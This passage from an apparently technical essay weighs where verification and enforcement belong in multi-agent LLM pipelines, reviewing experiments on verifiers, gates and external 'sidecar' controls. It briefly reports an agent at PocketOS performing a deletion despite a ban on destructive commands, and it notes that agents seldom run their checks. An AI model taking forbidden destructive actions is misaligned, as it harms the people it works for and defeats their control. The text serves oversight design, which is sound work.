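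Tran and colleagues argue against letting an agent enforce its own limits. A limit matters only when the agent would otherwise exceed it, and whatever leads the agent to exceed the limit can also lead it to misapply the limit. Enforcement therefore has to happen outside the agent, at a point that all of its outgoing actions pass through and that it can't alter. They propose running a separate program, called a sidecar, beside each agent. The sidecar can allow an action, remove part of its content, refuse it or ask the user. The company sets the rules from a system that the agents can't reach.

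This argument about placement is sound, and the deletion at PocketOS illustrates it, since only the agent there applied the ban on destructive commands.

Tran and colleagues also say their proposal follows the end-to-end argument. As they read it, the argument places a function at the endpoints when only the endpoints can perform it completely. Here the endpoint is the agent, which can't be relied on to restrain itself, so the function belongs elsewhere.

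Even if the endpoint can't do a job completely, it doesn't follow that something else can. Tran and colleagues address this by saying that a control outside the agent sees every outgoing flow and "leaves no part of the job to be completed elsewhere". That is plausible for a fixed rule, such as a ban on payments to accounts that aren't on the supplier list. But they also acknowledge that fixed rules can keep an agent from contacting an unapproved service and can't keep it from telling an approved one too much. For example, it may be appropriate to share a patient's medical details with a health application but not with a restaurant-booking service. To judge such cases, the sidecar needs information about the task's purpose. The design sends the harder cases to a model, which may make the same mistakes as the agent.

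In a 1998 restatement of the end-to-end argument, quoted by Clark and Blumenthal, the original authors say that a network layer should perform a function only if all its clients need it and the layer can implement it completely. The fixed rules in the proposal meet that standard, but the judgements about what is appropriate do not, because they need knowledge that only the company has.

The agent is also probably not the endpoint. It sits at the edge of the network, but the limit serves the company, so the company is the endpoint and the agent is an intermediate stage. This leads more directly to the same placement, because the company can't rely on an intermediate stage to restrain itself and so delegates the job to a program it controls, as the trust-to-trust argument allows. The proposal is therefore compatible with the end-to-end argument, but its closest precedent in the 1984 paper is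 the exception for network-wide encryption.

In the invoice pipeline, a sidecar for agent 5 could require that every payment go to an account on file, stay below a set limit and carry the verifier's approval. This would stop agent 5 from paying an account that isn't on file, but it would still allow the second payment for the same 40 chairs if the verifier had approved it, because the account and the amount would both meet the requirements.

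Clark and Blumenthal note that people trust a component for a particular role. Someone may rely on a router to forward packets without relying on it to keep them secret. The sidecar's role is narrow enough to implement in a few dozen lines of ordinary code, which a programmer at the company can read in full. The verifier has the much harder job of deciding whether the company owes the money, so the company should test it on mistakes its own agents have made.

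## What experiments on agent pipelines show

A test of the end-to-end argument has to put the same check in different places to show whether it belongs at the end or along the way. Very few experiments on whole teams of agents have done this, and most changed several things at once. Some compared having a check with having none. Others compared a check of the goal, such as whether a bank account belongs to the supplier, with a check of the output's form, such as whether the account number has the right length.

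### How teams of agents fail

Most later studies use the list of failures from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts identified 14 kinds of failure in 150 traces, which are records of what the agents in a run wrote and did. The experts' agreement was 0.88, where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement. OpenAI's o1 model then labelled 1,642 traces using the same categories.

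Three of the 14 kinds of failure concern verification. Agents stopped too early in 6.2% of failures, checked incompletely or not at all in 8.2%, and checked wrongly in 9.1%. These add up to 23.5%, but that isn't an estimate of the share of failures that better checking could catch. A good end check would also reject a result that went wrong because an agent misread its instructions, which is listed under another heading.

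Several of the systems had a verifier at the end that tested whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained. A chess program could pass without anyone checking that it followed the rules of chess. Although such a verifier runs last, it doesn't perform an end check, because it never compares the program with what the user asked for.

Cemri and colleagues then added a check of the overall goal to ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. Success rose from 8 of 32 programming tasks (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, it rose from 89.6% to 91.5%, or three more problems. This weakly supports claim (a), that checks along the way can't replace a check at the end. A difference of five tasks in 32 could be chance. The same change turned ChatDev's one-way sequence into a loop, and the extra rounds of work might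 have helped even without the new check.

In later work, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after the first mistake when agents debate a question over several rounds. They labelled 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer and found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of them. That figure is partly circular, since a debate that ends wrong has by definition not recovered. Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more useful. Of the successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error, and reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. The largest difference was that 60% of the failed debates kept a wrong framing of the question to the end, compared with 8% of the successful ones.

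A check strict enough to stop every debate containing an error would therefore have stopped nine in ten of the successful ones. This favours judging the result rather than each step. But the successful debates needed their errors corrected or outweighed along the way, because there was no final check to send a wrong answer back.

Pitre and colleagues also found that letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that combine several facts. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. Unlike the extra agents, the documents gave the agents something to compare their answers with.

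Other studies describe missing checks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability because no later stage checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Agents often don't test their work even when they can. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents ran a recognised checking command after only 6.2 to 13.6% of the turns in which they edited files.

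*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adapts the list to agents that work for different principals and can't see one another's context. It drops failures that depend on a shared conversation, such as losing its history, and adds new ones, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed ability. Some of the old failures take on a different meaning because success must be judged separately for each principal.

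### Checks that the planner writes

Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what a check should contain. In their system, VeriMAP, a planner divides a task into subtasks and writes checks for each one before the work starts. Some checks are short Python programs, and others are written instructions for a verifier model. An agent gets three attempts at a subtask. If no attempt passes every check, the planner makes a new plan and the work starts again, for at most five rounds.

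The experiments compared VeriMAP with two systems that also divide the task into subtasks. One had no verifier, and the other had a general verifier whose only criterion was the subtask's instruction. GPT-4.1 planned the subtasks, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini carried them out. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a single GPT-4.1 agent for comparison.

| Tasks | Single agent | No verifier | General verifier | Planner's checks |
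|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about news articles | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Harder programming tasks | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 40.5 |
| School mathematics | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 93.6 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 41.2 |

Adding a general verifier helped a great deal in school mathematics but not at all on the harder programming tasks. Replacing it with the planner's checks raised the programming score by 12 points. Both kinds of check came after each subtask, so the experiment shows that the content of a check matters but can't show where to put it.

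One of the Olympiad problems asks whether some real number x fails to solve this equation whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0

The agents solved the equation for a, got a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, and concluded that both numbers were answers. Only 2 is correct. Putting x = 2 into the original equation gives 16 = 0, so 2 is not a solution for any a. But x = −2 gives 0 = 0, so it is a solution for every a. The general verifier received only the result of the previous step and accepted both numbers. The planner's check also used an earlier step and rejected −2.

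That check sat in the middle of the pipeline, but it worked because the planner, which had access to the whole task, had specified what to test and what information the check needed. So the result supports the knowledge premise, that a checker must have the information needed to recognise a correct result. It also shows that the component with this information can pass some of it to an earlier check.

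VeriMAP's checks still missed many errors. On the Olympiad problems, 58.8% of the final answers were wrong, and the reported rate of wrongly accepted answers was 55.4%. If both are shares of all the problems, as the figures suggest, the checks accepted about 94% of the wrong final answers. Under the same assumption, the general verifier accepted every wrong program in the harder programming set. Retries had presumably removed many of the errors that the checks could detect, leaving mostly errors that the checks couldn't detect.

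The planner's checks weren't always better, either. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP got 55.8% of the news questions right, compared with 65.8% for the general verifier. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the figures were 64.6% and 79.0%. Nearly all the checks for these questions were written instructions rather than programs. On the Olympiad problems, VeriMAP was hardly better than a single GPT-4.1 agent. Much of the checks' benefit there came from making up for losses caused by dividing the work among weaker agents.

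### Checks that need no model

Checks in ordinary code take almost no compute to run. The pilot study in *VReAct* measured how much these checks could do alone, comparing five versions of the same agent in 47 runs. The agent used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to answer five questions that each require four linked facts from different paragraphs.

The two versions without verification produced no answers in 20 runs. They kept searching until they reached a limit on steps or tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. A third version had "gates", short programs that check, for example, whether there is an answer and whether the answer to a "who" question is a person or an organisation. It answered eight of ten questions correctly and declined to answer the other two. Across the pilot, the gates led to eight of the nine corrections, and a model acting as judge led to the other.

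These numbers are less impressive than they look. With the gates, the second run of each question repeated the first exactly, so the ten runs amount to five. The versions with gates also had a rule against repeating the same search, which alone might explain the improvement. No version gave a wrong final answer, so the pilot couldn't test whether the gates would catch one.

Adding a planner to the version with gates reduced its score from eight in ten to one in ten. Without the planner, the whole question was a single task, so the gates tested the final answer. With the planner, they mostly tested the answers to subtasks. The planner also split a budget of 12 steps among four subtasks, leaving only three for each. That probably lowered the score more than moving the checks did, so the drop is weak evidence for checking at the end.

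One failed run is better evidence for claim (a). The agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, on England's behalf, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The right answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico, but then looked for a navigator associated with that region and wrongly chose Giovanni Battista Caviglia. The next subtask built on this and returned James Cook. Each of these answers passed its gates because it had the right type and came from a paragraph the agent had retrieved. Someone could detect the error only by comparing the chain of answers with the original question.

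But stopping this mistake would not have required an end check. The third subtask required a region but received a person. *VReAct* proposes a gate that compares the expected and received types at the handoff. That gate would have stopped this run early, although it would miss a chain in which the types matched but the people were wrong.

### A verifier that could not approve anything

An end check can test the right goal in the right place and still be useless. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) built a team of agents to work on an open problem in coding theory. Two people exchange bits while an adversary erases some of them, and the agents had to find the largest share of erasures that still lets the message through. Mathematicians know only that the answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. Nobody had written the relevant mathematics in a form a proof checker could use, so language models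 had to judge the proofs.

The researchers ran the system three times, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in turn as the prover. The runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694. Whenever the prover claimed a complete proof, all three models reviewed it, and the system would accept it only if all three approved.

Twelve proofs reached this review, and none passed. In ten cases, the Claude verifier returned an error or a response that the software couldn't read. The system recorded each of these as a rejection, so under the unanimity rule those ten proofs would have failed however good they were. The output looked the same as if every verifier had rejected the proof on its merits.

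Treating an error as a rejection keeps unchecked proofs out, and requiring unanimity guards against one careless reviewer, but together these rules make acceptance depend on every verifier working. If each of three verifiers fails to return a verdict 10% of the time, a perfect proof fails the review 27% of the time. Recording missing verdicts separately from rejections and asking again would avoid this. Without that separate record, if the verifier in the invoice pipeline broke down for a day, the company would see 200 rejected invoices and might spend the next day looking for mistakes in them.

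Requiring more than one approval mattered in three cases, where the Gemini verifier approved purported proofs that the answer was exactly 2/3 and the GPT verifier rejected them. With Gemini as the only verifier, the system would have reported a solution each time. However, no expert has examined those proofs, and a second review by Gemini might also have rejected them. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of reviewing a proof twice.

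The system also extracted useful intermediate results, called lemmas, from the proofs and reviews and saved them in a library that all three runs shared. Of the 93 lemmas, 24 came from reviews, all of which criticized rejected proofs. One reviewer had pointed out that an equation in a proof gave p = 4/9, not the 5/8 stated in the proof. The library stored this as a separate result, with no indication that it came from a refutation. Agents later consulted the library 1,469 times, and 174 of the answers cited at least one lemma from a review.

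Reviewing finished proofs did not protect the library, because the system saved lemmas whether or not a proof passed. A check when each lemma was saved could have kept its context or left the lemma out. This is a reason to doubt claim (b), that earlier checks affect only cost, when agents share a memory. It does not refute the claim, because Xu and colleagues measured how often agents saw these lemmas, not whether the agents' proofs got worse.

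Context can disappear in an ordinary handoff too. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), one model summarised a message, another compressed it for storage, and a third decided whether to approve the action it described. Notes that something was unverified often disappeared, and the deciding model approved risky actions more often when they did. Restoring a tag where the note had been reduced risky approvals by 15 to 27 percentage points, but they stayed well above the level when the original note survived. A better summariser usually kept the note's words but tended to put the authorisation first and the warning last, and risky approvals remained high. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters in the summarising and compressing stages.

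### How errors grow when agents work together

The largest of these experiments compared ways of organising agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and a planning game. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose outputs the system joined together without comparing them;
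- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigned the work and cross-checked the results;
- a decentralised team, whose members debated with one another;
- a hybrid of the last two.

All of them had the same total budget of tokens. The last column below follows from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Success rate | "Error amplification" | Failed tasks relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
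| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent agents failed only about 18% more tasks than a single agent did. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no statistically significant relation to success.

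The independent agents had no checks at all, even at the end, so the contrast between 17.2 and 4.4 also doesn't show that checks along the way are better than a check at the end. These agents also worked in parallel rather than passing work from one to the next. The orchestrator divided up the work as well as checking it, so its effect isn't due to checking alone.

Results on particular tasks show how much the division of work mattered. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and a centralised team 63.1%. Independent agents did about 57% better than the single agent without any cross-checking, so most of the centralised team's gain came from researching several topics at once. In the planning game, the success rate fell from 56.8% for one agent to 28.2% for a centralised team and 17.0% for independent agents. A single agent could finish some of these tasks in three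 moves, while a team used up its budget on messages about them.

This experiment shows that when every arrangement has the same budget, coordination, including the checking that comes with it, can use more resources than its benefits justify. Checking every handoff in a short, simple pipeline could have the same effect. The experiment does not settle the end-to-end argument's question of where to place checks.

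### The same check in different places

Singh and Pawar came closest to a direct test. They planted false figures at the start of their financial report pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and tested two ways of using the same program to check numbers. It either checked only the final report or checked after every agent and passed its corrections on to the next.

Final reports retained 60.7% of the false figures with no check, 58.4% with a check only at the end, and 16.2% with a check after every agent. The first check had the largest effect, reducing survival at the next stage by 26.6 percentage points, while the third added only 1.5 points of coverage. With all the checks, 96 of 140 reports contained no false figures, compared with 28 of 140 without them.

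The comparison was uneven, so this is weaker evidence against claim (b) than it looks. The end check could detect a false figure but could not get it fixed, because no agent came after it and the pipeline had no way to send the report back. The 1984 file transfer, by contrast, tries again when its end check fails.

In the detection test that Singh and Pawar ran on the same kind of pipeline, a program recognised 67% of the false figures in the final report. If the writer had corrected every one of those, roughly 20% of the planted figures would have survived (0.33 × 60.7%), close to the 16.2% that survived with checks at every stage. That estimate is optimistic, because agents sometimes ignored the corrections they received. Still, most of the advantage of the earlier checks may have come from the chance to correct errors, and only a small part from their position. The experiment is evidence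 against claim (b) for pipelines that can't send work back, but the recovery premise already fails for those pipelines.

Two other papers provide parts of a better comparison between checking each step and checking the finished work. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used one verifier both to choose each step and to choose among finished answers. Choosing each step from nine candidates, rather than generating only one, raised the success rate from 48.7% to 55.7% on one set of agent tasks and from 49.8% to 54.3% on another. Choosing among finished answers raised it by 9.5 percentage points on a set of programming tasks. Because the tasks were different, the larger gain from choosing among finished answers doesn't show which use of the verifier is better. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) combines the two approaches for software by checking the specification, the plan and the task list before any agent writes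 code, then running tests on the code.

None of these experiments compared checking only at the end, checking only at the steps, and doing both, with the same budget for each. Anchan and Sen's handoff model counts each check against a fixed budget, but they haven't tested that part. The million-step puzzle experiment used votes at every step and didn't test any other arrangement.

The invoice pipeline would be a good place to run the missing experiment. All three versions would use the same verifier and records, spend the same total per invoice, and be able to send rejected work back. The version with checks only at the end would spend what it saved on more attempts or a better model. The mistakes would be the agents' own rather than planted. The company would count wrong payments separately from invoices that never got paid, since a verifier that rejected everything would prevent all wrong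 payments but leave every invoice unpaid.

It would also need far more cases than most of these studies had. In the earlier calculation for this pipeline, about 3 in every 1,000 accepted payments were wrong with only an end check, and about 0.3 in 1,000 with stage checks as well. With 1,000 accepted payments in each version, there would probably be about three wrong payments in one and none in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 in each, the expected numbers would be about 30 and 3.
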